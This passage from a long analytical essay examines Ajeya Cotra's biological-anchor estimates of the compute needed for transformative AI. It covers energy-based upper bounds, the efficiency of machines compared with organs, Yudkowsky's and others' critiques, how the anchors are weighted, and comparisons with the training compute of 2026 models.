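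The total for evolution reaches 1e44 FLOP only if 1e24 insect neurons each compute as fast as a human neuron. A human neuron uses about 2e-10 watts, regardless of how many FLOP we assign to it, so 1e24 of them would need about 2e14 watts, nearly twice the power left over from photosynthesis. Insect neurons are smaller and presumably use less energy, but they may well also compute less. This is another reason to think 1e44 is too high.

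The same method gives a limit for all nervous systems together. If all the power left over from photosynthesis had gone to neurons as efficient as ours, they would have performed about 5e27 FLOP/s. Over the 1e16 seconds since the first animals appeared, that comes to 5e43 FLOP, which is 500 times Cotra's estimate. The calculation assumes that photosynthesis always produced as much as it does today. It also uses 1e15 FLOP/s for the human brain, and a higher figure would raise the limit in proportion.

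### From energy on Earth to compute in a machine

All these conversions treat natural processes as if they were made of FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt find this step strange and say it may be fundamentally flawed. They accept that neurons process information, but they are unsure whether the same is true of the decay of dead matter, the extinction of a species or the loss of a gene from a population, all of which happen during evolution and within Earth's energy budget. Their best guess is that Erdil's figure covers everything neurons did plus a large surplus, so they consider it a more reliable upper limit than Cotra's on the computing she was trying to count.

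The energy-based figure of 1e45 FLOP is not necessarily an upper limit on the compute needed to re-run evolution, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself. A brain runs on 20 watts, which allows at most 7e21 bit erasures per second, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the random behaviour of its individual molecules would take 1e43 FLOP/s. If a re-run needed nearly that much detail, a computer using all the energy Earth receives would run it more slowly than evolution happened. If it needed only simple neurons in a simple world, 1e45 FLOP would be far more than enough. We cannot tell from the energy Earth receives how much detail a re-run would need.

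Energy does limit how much computation anyone could run. A V100 chip uses about 3e-12 joules per FLOP, so running Erdil's 1e45 FLOP on V100s would take 3e33 joules, most of the sunlight Earth absorbs in a billion years. Cotra's 1e41 FLOP would take the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 75,000 years.

Better chips would need far less energy. A chip that worked at the Landauer limit and erased 512 bits per FLOP, as in the efficient multiplier that Carlsmith cites, could perform 1e41 FLOP on about 1.5e23 joules. That is still all the sunlight Earth absorbs in two weeks, or about 90 years of human energy use at the 5e13 watts that Kleidon estimates for industry and harvested plants combined. Cotra's forecast does not require anyone to use this much energy, because it assumes that better algorithms will keep lowering the compute needed.

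## Whether evolved brains are a guide to engineered machines

The anchors estimate how much computation nature used. To apply them to AI, a forecaster must also estimate how much computation a machine needs, compared with biology, to get the same result. Cotra used a factor of ten for running a model and a thousand for the lifetime anchor, and did not adjust the evolution anchor. Her evidence included Paul Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts.

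### Machines and organs

In 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reprinted Christiano's results case by case:

| Machine | Natural counterpart | Measure | How the machine compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Plant | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
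| Solar panel | Plant | Time to capture the energy it took to build | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Time to store the energy it took to build | 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 chip | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Light sensor | Eye | Performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
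| Vehicles and robots | Moving animals | Energy use | 100 times worse |

Cotra summarised these results as a gap of one to three orders of magnitude in energy use and three to five in manufacturing cost, so her factors of ten and a thousand are the low ends of the two ranges.

The individual figures are very rough. Christiano calculated that a dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over a week, and guessed that kidneys use half a watt, based on their share of body weight. For manufacturing, he converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour and compared the result with the food energy in living tissue. This gave about 2 kilowatt-hours for a brain and 1.2 million for twenty V100s, which cost $60,000. He thought this overstated the gap about tenfold, and the gap in his table is even smaller.

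The comparison between the chip and the brain is the most relevant, but it assumes that a brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, the figure in dispute. It also compares only hardware. Cotra needed to know how many FLOP a program uses to do a brain's work, and none of Christiano's cases measures that.

Christiano's choice of cases also matters, because an artificial organ has to do a job that evolution had already refined, in conditions that suit the natural organ. Machines would have looked much better if the list had included multiplying long numbers or carrying heavy cargo through the air. Christiano wanted a more representative sample, but noted that it is hard to say what that would be.

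In flight, the size of the advantage that evolved designs have over engineered ones depends on the measure used. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared nine machines with a monarch butterfly and a wandering albatross. On mass times distance per unit of energy, the albatross was two to eight times better than the best machine, a Boeing 747. On distance per unit of energy, the butterfly beat the best machine, a model aeroplane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

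In 2022 AI Impacts added one solar-powered aircraft, the Airbus Zephyr S. This made the best machine 50 times better than the best animal on the first measure, and reduced the butterfly's lead on the second to a factor of about 200.

The Zephyr's score probably leaves out most of the sunlight it uses. The score implies that one joule moves 112 kilograms of aircraft one metre, which would require air resistance of less than a thousandth of the aircraft's weight. For the best gliders it is about a seventieth. The albatross also gets outside energy, from the wind. So even for flight, no single factor converts nature's efficiency into an engineer's. Comparisons like these make Cotra's factors of ten and a thousand believable, but they would make many other factors believable too.

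### What Moravec and Kurzweil predicted

Moravec and Kurzweil effectively assumed that a machine would need the same amount of compute as the brain, a factor of one, since they looked for the year when computers would match the brain. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) describes forecasts by both men. Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, reported in 2015 that Kurzweil expected hardware to match the brain by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow around 2030.

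| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: supercomputers reach 1e13 operations per second, and human-level AI arrives, around 2010 | The hardware arrived in time, but the AI did not |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap machines reach 1e14 operations per second in the 2020s | Nearly exact, since a gaming card from 2022 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys 2e16 operations per second in 2023 | The same card costs more than $1,000 and is about 240 times too slow |
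| Kurzweil: human-level AI arrives around 2030 | Not yet due |

Yudkowsky says that the hardware in Moravec's first forecast arrived in 2008, though the fastest supercomputer had passed that speed by 2002. Either way, Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about the AI. Kurzweil may turn out to be wrong about the hardware but right about the AI. Counting less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap between his hardware forecast and the actual hardware, but not close it. His date for AI now looks plausible, given OpenAI's view of GPT-6 Astra. The hardware date was not a good guide to the AI date in either case, though two forecasters are too few to establish a rule.

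Assuming that a machine must match the brain can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Dettmers argued that Kurzweil relied on outdated neuroscience, and that discoveries about dendrites and proteins had raised estimates of how much computation the brain does by many orders of magnitude. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by superhuman AI, was unlikely this century. But a higher estimate for the brain implies a later date for AI only if machines must do as much computation as brains.

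### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra's approach implies that Moravec's main mistake was leaving out training. In 1988, when Moravec was writing, researchers mostly programmed AI by hand and could train networks only a few layers deep, so he had little reason to expect training to use vastly more computation than running the system. Yudkowsky thinks adding training repeats Moravec's mistake with a different quantity.

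He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could chart the first but knew almost nothing about the other two, and being wrong about either was enough to ruin his forecast.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the brain's energy use. It would be absurd to predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, and people can see this because they know something about how cells and chips use energy. Yudkowsky says that computation seems a better guide only because nobody knows how brains use it or how the first AGI will. There is no particular reason to expect the two unknown quantities to match. A wide range around the brain's figure does not help if that figure should not be at the centre.

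He also expects that a machine could eventually do a brain's work with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a fraction of a second can take only about 100 successive steps, with huge numbers of cells working in parallel. A chip can perform a billion successive steps a second, and it can do parallel work one piece at a time. But adding more slow parts doesn't generally speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the last. Some of the brain's computation may therefore be needed only because its parts are slow.

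New methods are a further problem for Cotra's forecast. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky points out that, at this rate, someone using the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaGo Zero. He finds this unbelievable, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train deep networks. The winning entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, since there was no standard way to get better results from one larger model with the same effort. On this view, whoever builds AGI will use a new method rather than a more efficient version of Cotra's training plan, and nobody can yet calculate how much compute that method needs.

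Yudkowsky wrote the essay as an invented debate, and he gives his opponents a good reply. They argue that if Cotra's plan would work, her figure is at least a soft upper limit, and if it would not, Yudkowsky cannot also say that the figure is predictably too high. He concedes that this is partly fair and separates his two claims. He says that the method gives very little information about dates, and that he has other reasons for expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did.

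He also doubted that the plan would work, because he suspected that a network of GPT-3's design, even scaled up to the size of a brain, would improve only a little beyond GPT-3's level. That now looks wrong, since later models have gone far beyond GPT-3, and Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review finds no change of method as large as the one he expected. But his argument about energy does not depend on that guess.

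### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date that Cotra's method produced. He cites Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, the claim that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2052, 32 years ahead. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he may have chosen the number as a joke, since he mentions Platt's law in the same speech. Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast for hardware were each only 22 years ahead.

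Matthew Barnett tested the law on AI forecasts that AI Impacts had collected. Astral Codex Ten reports that the trend across all of them fitted the law poorly. The fit improved when he left out predictions later than 2100, a step he admitted was arbitrary. The median forecast was then 25 years ahead.

A tendency like this is a reason to check whether forecasters adjust uncertain inputs until the answer feels reasonable, but it does not show that any of Cotra's inputs is wrong. By 2022 she had also moved her own median to 2040, only 18 years ahead.

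### Replies from the defenders of compute

Karnofsky replied that he would take watts seriously if they had the same relationship to AI progress as computation does. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power for computing, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power use, and begin to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions, and that extra power is useful mainly because it allows more computation.

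This is a good answer to the claim that computation is as arbitrary a measure as watts. But AI could improve steadily with compute and still reach the human level at a thousandth of the brain's compute, or at a thousand times as much. Comparisons with simpler animals might help to locate that point, but they are hard to interpret. Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee, whose brain performs a similar amount of computation. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked what ability the two were being compared on. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argued that if matching a brain's computing power made it easy to match its abilities, supercomputers should already have been doing better at matching spiders' agility and vision.

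Cotra's anchors cover seventeen orders of magnitude, and she reserved 10% of her probability for the chance that all of them were too low, so she did not claim that a machine would need exactly as much computation as a brain. But her median date depends on how she distributed probability within that range, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the date even if the range is sound.

Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, argued that compute explains more of the historical progress in AI than research effort does, because computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. Extra compute also lets researchers run more experiments and makes some existing ideas practical. Dettmers gives the example of neural network ideas from the 1990s that weren't feasible until researchers could run them on graphics chips.

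Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method works well only over a certain range of compute. With little compute, a new method may be hardly better than an old one, but it keeps improving after the old one has levelled off. If researchers usually find a suitable method soon after the compute for it becomes available, compute is a reasonable guide to progress even though methods change.

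Chess provides some evidence for both sides. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later one. He estimated that modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have made the compute far more than 1,000 times cheaper. The software gain means that the compute needed halved about every three and a half years over twenty years, a little slower than Cotra assumed. But he added that the old programs basically cannot reach modern strength however much compute they get.

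Hardware therefore did more than software to make the old standard cheaper to reach, as Shulman's argument would suggest. But reaching the new standard required new software, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. AGI was a new standard in 2020, but Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on an old one, by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen. Shulman has a good case for making compute the main input to a forecast, but his argument does not show how much compute AGI needs. And if methods change every few orders of magnitude of compute, Cotra's formula, which she based on the networks of 2020, may not apply to the method that achieves AGI.

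Defenders of the anchors also argue that researchers can measure the conversion factor between brains and machines. They can record how much compute AI uses to match people at different tasks, and see how the factor varies and changes over time. Estimates that scale up from vision, speech and translation attempt this, but the factor varies enormously between tasks, and nobody can measure it for a task that machines cannot yet do.

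### A ship the size of the Moon

Alexander illustrates the case against anchors with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that a ship will too once it is as large. He takes the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, about a tenth of its true diameter. The largest ship of 1858, the *Great Eastern*, was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length roughly every 18 years. Reaching the size of his Moon would require a ship 1,750 times longer, or about 10.8 doublings, which would take 194 years. The scientist therefore predicts space travel in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to get that result.

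The scientist's mistake resembles Moravec's in 1988. Both extrapolated from something they could measure and left out an invention they could not foresee. The analogy also shows that an example from nature does not set a minimum for engineered machines, since spacecraft turned out to be far smaller than the Moon.

Ship size is a poor analogy for compute, however. Building larger ships brought nobody closer to space, while AI systems have kept improving as developers used more compute. Compute can also make up for a lack of knowledge. With enough of it, a program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or a programmer could re-run evolution. Building a larger ship is not a practical way to make up for not knowing how to reach space.

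Aeroplanes are a closer comparison. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines someone objecting that a diagram of a bird's bones, muscles and wings leaves out the tiny air currents between its feathers. Engineers learned to fly without copying those currents. One speaker in the piece suggests that the key variables for AI are network size and training time. If so, the brain is a sensible source of rough values for both, though a machine may not need the same ones.

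An anchor is stronger or weaker evidence that an amount of compute is enough depending on what nature has achieved with that amount. Brains think, so a machine that performs as much computation should be able to think with the right software, provided that researchers have counted the brain's computation correctly. Evolution produced intelligence, though perhaps with a great deal of luck. A child learns within the lifetime figure, but starts with an inherited brain. No animal has ever learned in the way that the neural network anchors describe, so whether their figures are enough depends on whether trends measured on much smaller networks continue. Cotra gave these anchors 65% of the weight in her forecast.

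## Where the orders of magnitude come from

The estimates mentioned so far range from about 1e11 to 1e43 FLOP/s for running compute and from 1e24 to 1e60 FLOP for training compute. Much of this spread comes from people estimating different things, not from disagreement. Some also gave best guesses, while others gave amounts they thought would be enough, or upper limits on the compute that the brain or evolution could have used.

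### Running compute, sorted by claim

| Method | FLOP/s | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Running the brain's methods directly (Byrnes) | 1e11 to 1e12 | Best guess |
| Scaling up speech and translation systems (Drexler) | 1e12 to 1e13 | Best guess |
| Scaling up the retina (Moravec) | 1e14 | Best guess |
| Byrnes's figure with a safety margin | 1e14 | Enough |
| Drexler's figure with a safety margin | 1e15 | Enough |
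| Weighing several methods together (Carlsmith) | 1e15 | Probably enough |
| Counting spikes (Carlsmith) | 1e13 to 1e17 | Enough, if fairly simple neuron models work |
| Scaling up image classifiers (Carlsmith) | 1e13 to 3e17 | Best guess |
| Converting links followed per second (AI Impacts) | 1e16 to 3e17 | Best guess |
| Predicting the retina's spikes, then scaling up | 1e16 to 1e20 | Enough for a detailed copy |
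| Emulating individual neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 1e18 | Enough for a detailed copy |
| Imitating each neuron with a compact model | 2e18 | Enough for a detailed copy |
| Imitating each neuron with a deep network | 2e21 | Enough for a detailed copy |
| Landauer limit on 20 watts | 7e21 | Ceiling, in bit erasures |
| Emulating single molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 1e43 | Enough for a detailed copy |

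The estimates of 1e43 and 1e15 are compatible, because doing the brain's tasks may not require tracking every molecule. Every figure above 3e17 is either an upper bound or an estimate for copying the brain's parts in detail. Without those figures, the range shrinks from 32 orders of magnitude to about six and a half.

Drexler and Carlsmith disagree even though both arrive at 1e15. Drexler's figure includes a margin of at least a hundredfold, while 1e15 is also close to Carlsmith's median for one type of brain model. The best guesses from Byrnes and AI Impacts differ by at least four orders of magnitude.

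### Training compute, sorted by claim

| Method | FLOP | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| One brain growing up | 1e24 to 1e25 | Best guess of what nature used |
| Lifetime anchor, allowing for less efficient machines | 1e27 | Best guess, if training resembles a childhood |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | Best guess, if feedback within minutes is enough |
| Genome anchor | 3e33 | Best guess, if about 1e9 parameters are enough |
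| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | Best guess, if feedback takes hours or days |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | Best guess, if feedback takes months or years |
| All nervous systems during evolution | 1e41 | Best guess of what nature used, and a soft upper limit on training |
| The same, corrected for luck | 1e41 to 1e47 | Best guess for a re-run |
| All neurons that photosynthesis could have powered | 5e43 | Ceiling, at the human brain's efficiency |
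| All computing done by living things (Erdil) | 1e45 | Best guess, offered as a ceiling |
| Simulating every molecule (Meandering Moose) | 1e60 | Enough for a detailed copy |

The figures of 1e24 and 1e41 could both be right, because the first is for a childhood and the second is for the whole of animal evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the evolution anchor tend not to say whether they mean the computation evolution performed or the compute needed to re-run it. Cotra's 1e41 and Erdil's 1e45 estimate past computation, while the 1e60 estimates the compute a simulation would need.

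The remaining gap is the fourteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's medians, which run from 1e27 for the lifetime anchor to 1e41 for evolution. Each median depends on a condition, so two people could accept all six medians and still disagree about how much compute AGI needs, because they differ on which condition holds.

### Dividing up the spread

| Source of the spread | Size in orders of magnitude | What could narrow it |
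|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 1 | Better maps of brain tissue |
| Average firing rate | 1, or 2 if it may be as high as 10 a second | Better recordings |
| FLOP per spike | 2 | Tests of simple neuron models |
| Biological detail, from spiking neurons to metabolic chemistry | 7 | Partly experiments, partly a choice of goal |
| How training data grows with model size | 1 | Training experiments |
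| Horizon length, from the middle of the short range to the middle of the long one | 6 | Partly training experiments |
| Efficiency of machines compared with biology | 4, from 10 to 100,000 times worse | Building the machine |
| Whether training is like a childhood or like evolution | 17 | No biological measurement |

These sizes overlap, so they cannot be added together. For example, FLOP per spike is part of the question of how much biological detail to include, and the estimates for different horizons cover much of the range between the childhood and evolution estimates.

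The gaps in the first two rows are among the smallest, and ordinary measurement could close them. Estimates of basic facts about the brain can still change a lot. Neuroscientists long accepted that there were ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one. But a perfect count of synapses and spikes would not show how much computation each spike requires.

Experiments could also narrow the uncertainty about how much biological detail matters. Carlsmith suggests simulating a simple animal such as *C. elegans* accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour in many settings, then finding out how much detail researchers can remove without losing that behaviour. He also wants more work on how large a network has to be to predict what a neuron does. Spieler and colleagues have since done some of this with their compact neuron model. With more time, Carlsmith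 would have looked first at models that average over groups of neurons.

Other questions about detail require choosing what counts as doing the job in the brain's way. Carlsmith asks whether a program would count as a brain simulation if it divided work between two hemispheres as the brain does but used unrelated methods within each. The same problem arises even with the 6502 microprocessor, which engineers understand completely. The number of FLOP/s needed to play the video game *Donkey Kong* the way a 6502 does depends on whether a copy must reproduce the chip's transistors, its logic circuits or only its overall design.

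Researchers can also use small tasks to measure the effect of horizon length, but the horizon for training a model to do the work of a scientist or a manager depends on shortcuts that developers have yet to find.

The choice between a childhood and evolution is different, because better biology would not settle it. Even if biologists learned exactly how much computation each involved, the two figures might still be seventeen orders of magnitude apart. Nobody would know whether the computation needed to train a machine fell between them, or where, because that depends on how well artificial training works. The efficiency factor has the same problem. Only a machine that does everything a brain does would show how its efficiency compares with the brain's, and once it existed, nobody would need the anchor.

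### How errors multiply

Carlsmith's spike-based estimate multiplies the number of synapses, spikes per second and FLOP per spike. The first two each have a range of one order of magnitude and the third has a range of two, so the estimate spans four orders of magnitude, from 1e13 FLOP/s with the lowest values to 1e17 FLOP/s with the highest.

The result reaches either end only if all three numbers are extreme in the same direction. Suppose instead that they are independent and log-uniform, which means that equal distances on a scale of powers of ten are equally likely. A synapse count between 1e14 and 3e14 is then about as likely as one between 3e14 and 1e15. The chance that the result is less than s orders of magnitude above its minimum, for s up to 1, is:

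(s³ ÷ 6) ÷ (1 × 1 × 2) = s³ ÷ 12

This reaches 5% when s is 0.84. The distribution is symmetric, so the middle 90% of the probability spans 4 − 2 × 0.84, or about 2.3, orders of magnitude.

| Assumption about the three numbers | Range containing 90% of the probability | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7e13 to 1.4e16 FLOP/s | 2.3 |
| All high or all low together | 1.6e13 to 6e16 FLOP/s | 3.6 |

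Errors in the inputs to a brain-based estimate can partly cancel or add up. If the brain has more synapses than expected, each spike probably uses more energy, so Lennie's energy budget would allow fewer spikes, partly offsetting the higher synapse count. Errors about how complex the brain's computation is probably add up instead. Carlsmith expects that if synapses do sophisticated computing, dendrites are more likely to do so as well. He also has the impression that experts tend to be consistent in favouring either simple or complex models.

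The calculation also assumes that spikes and synapses are the right things to count. Carlsmith assigns only about 60% probability to the range between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, compared with 100% in the calculation above. The other 40% mostly reflects doubt about whether this kind of model is right, which more precise values for the three numbers would do little to remove.

### Why agreement can mislead

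Averaging several estimates reduces error only as far as the errors are independent. Suppose four methods each have a typical error of two orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of one. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average is:

2 × √(0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6 orders of magnitude

Many estimates of running compute share inputs. AI Impacts counts spikes at synapses to get its figure for links per second, and Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's version of the same count. If spikes are the wrong unit, all three estimates fail.

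Figures can also agree by coincidence. Carlsmith lists three estimates of about 1e21 operations per second besides the one from the deep network. Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors, Jack Tuszynski counted states of microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their shape, and Dettmers looked mainly at dendrites. The three researchers attribute most of the brain's computing to different parts, so their similar totals do little to support one another.

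In Cotra's forecast, the main shared input is the brain's speed. The table scales her medians for a brain a hundred times slower or faster than 1e15 FLOP/s:

| Anchor | Brain at 1e13 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e25 | 1e27 | 1e29 |
| Short horizon | 3e27 | 1e31 | 4e34 |
| Genome | 3e31 | 3e33 | 3e35 |
| Medium horizon | 8e30 | 3e34 | 1e38 |
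| Long horizon | 3e34 | 1e38 | 4e41 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e41 | 1e41 |

Changing the estimate of the brain's computing speed moves five of the six anchors in the same direction. The three neural network anchors move almost twice as far in orders of magnitude, because the brain's speed also affects their data requirements. The evolution anchor is unaffected only if the error is specific to human brains. If every spike takes a hundred times more computation than expected, in worms as well as people, the evolution estimate also rises a hundredfold.

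Cotra set the evolution anchor partly by comparing it with the long-horizon anchor. She saw good reasons to lower the evolution anchor but left it alone, partly because a large reduction would have put it below the long-horizon anchor. That seemed strange to her, because the evolution anchor is meant to represent less efficient training. The two anchors are fairly close, but because they were not set independently, this is weak evidence for either.

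### How Cotra combined the anchors

Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and gave each a probability:

| Hypothesis | Median in FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | Higher | 10% | 100% |

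Because no company had yet built a transformative model, she first ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The lifetime anchor's median is 1e28 here because of this adjustment.

She then chose the weights largely from the top down. Her 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, together with an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor's, left 10% for evolution. The final distribution is a mixture:

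chance that X FLOP is enough = sum of (weight × chance that X is enough under that hypothesis)

For example, 1e31 FLOP is the short-horizon median, so that anchor contributes half of its 20%, or 10 percentage points. It is also above the lifetime median, so the lifetime anchor contributes at least 2.5 points more. The other anchors add smaller amounts, because their wide distributions put some probability on values far below their medians.

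When the distributions are mixed, the running total of the weights passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the combined median should be fairly near 3e34. A weighted average of the six medians would be far higher, about 1e40, almost all of it from evolution, which has 10% of the weight and a median of 1e41. The anchors are rival hypotheses, so mixing them preserves their disagreement and usually gives a wider range than most of them have individually. Combining independent measurements of one quantity would instead narrow the range.

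### What the weights mean

Cotra gives the medium-horizon anchor a weight of 30%, meaning she is 30% confident that the least compute needed is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts. She would say an anchor was right if a successful training run used an amount of compute well within its range, even if the training looked nothing like her description.

The anchors' ranges overlap heavily. A successful run of 1e34 FLOP would be unsurprising under the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, so it would not show which analogy was right. Results can therefore test the combined distribution but can hardly test the weight given to each anchor. Some changes in weight also make little difference. For example, moving ten percentage points from the genome anchor to the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the combined distribution, because their medians are only one order of magnitude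 apart.

Cotra put the chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be enough at 80%, but she could see how someone might put it at about a third. If that person agreed with her about evolution, the evolution anchor's weight would rise from 10% to about 57%. The cumulative probability would then pass 50% at around 1e41 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude higher than before, with no change to any biological figure.

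The same weights determine how much doubts about one anchor matter. Nuño Sempere objected that the evolution anchor omits the animals' surroundings, and he carried that extra uncertainty through to the forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt recommend his approach to readers who accept the criticism. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that simulating the surroundings would make re-running evolution infeasible. Half of the evolution anchor's 10% then moves to "none of these", and the chance that at least one anchor is enough falls from 90% to 85%. The median hardly moves, because 80% of the weight is on anchors that require less compute. For someone who gives the evolution anchor 57%, the same doubt would lower the chance that at least one anchor is enough from 90% to about 62%.

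*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report as the most useful on the subject so far, but notes that its compute distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and doubts that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. A simple calculation supports that doubt. Suppose someone knew only the figures for a childhood and for evolution, spread 90% of their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude between 1e24 and 1e41, and kept 10% for higher values. Their median would be about 3e33 FLOP, only about ten times lower than the medium-horizon median. The neural network anchors explain in detail why the answer might lie in the middle of the range, but they change the median very little.

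*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* sees some value in using such estimates privately, with full awareness of their limits, but argues that it is a mistake to publish a number that needs so many caveats. Cotra had a similar worry, and asked readers not to share the draft in forms that would lose the detail, such as posting only its main graphs on social media. The draft became influential anyway. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which it was the second most common source for people's views about when transformative AI would arrive, though they think most people took only a rough estimate from it.

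## How the estimates compare with AI since 2020

OpenAI used about 3e23 FLOP to train GPT-3, the leading language model when Cotra wrote her report in 2020, and about 2e25 to train GPT-4, released in 2023. xAI's Grok 4 later held the record at about 5e26, by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-6 Astra now holds it at 9.4e26, roughly 3,000 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a larger increase since 2020, about 10,000-fold, because it follows the trend among the five largest language models instead of comparing two models.

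GPT-3 wrote fluent text but was unreliable at tasks of more than a few steps. The leading models of late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus.

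These models still seem to fall short of the full range of human cognitive work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Tasks from one research institute are a narrow sample, but a fully general system should have met its standard.

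Training compute explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes to OpenAI concentrating on the later stages of training and applying them to a smaller model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have also raised abilities by using more compute when they run. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

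The compute figures have gaps too. According to Our World in Data, the seven highest in Epoch AI's data all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. None are Anthropic's, although Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an index score of 164, just behind Astra's 166. Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. Those estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute produces more ability, because Epoch AI assumes this relationship when making them.

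### Which anchors this compute has reached

Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so they should be compared with effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the gain in efficiency by how many times more compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a common estimate, the gain over the 6.3 years between GPT-3 and Astra is 3^6.3, or about 1,000:

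9.4e26 FLOP × 1,000 = about 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms

| Anchor | Cotra's median, in FLOP | Compared with Astra's actual compute | Compared with Astra's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27 | About equal | 1,000 times lower |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 10,000 times higher | 10 times higher |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 million times higher | 3,000 times higher |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30 million times higher | 30,000 times higher |
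| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1e11 times higher | 1e8 times higher |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e14 times higher | 1e11 times higher |

Training GPT-4 took more than the 1e24 FLOP that Cotra estimates a brain performs between birth and age 32. Training Astra took more than even the median of her lifetime anchor, which she adjusted to 1e28 FLOP. No known training run has reached the medians of her other anchors, which make up most of her forecast.

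The threefold rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three similar-looking estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold from the falling price of using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep that price close to the cost of running the models, so dividing out the fall in hardware prices leaves the gain from better algorithms.

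That last estimate is of the compute needed to run a model, so it doesn't confirm the figure for training. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability measured. Astra's effective compute would be about 6e30 FLOP at Amodei's fourfold rate and about 5e27 at the 1.3-fold rate that Cotra assumed. Both figures lie between her lifetime and short-horizon medians.

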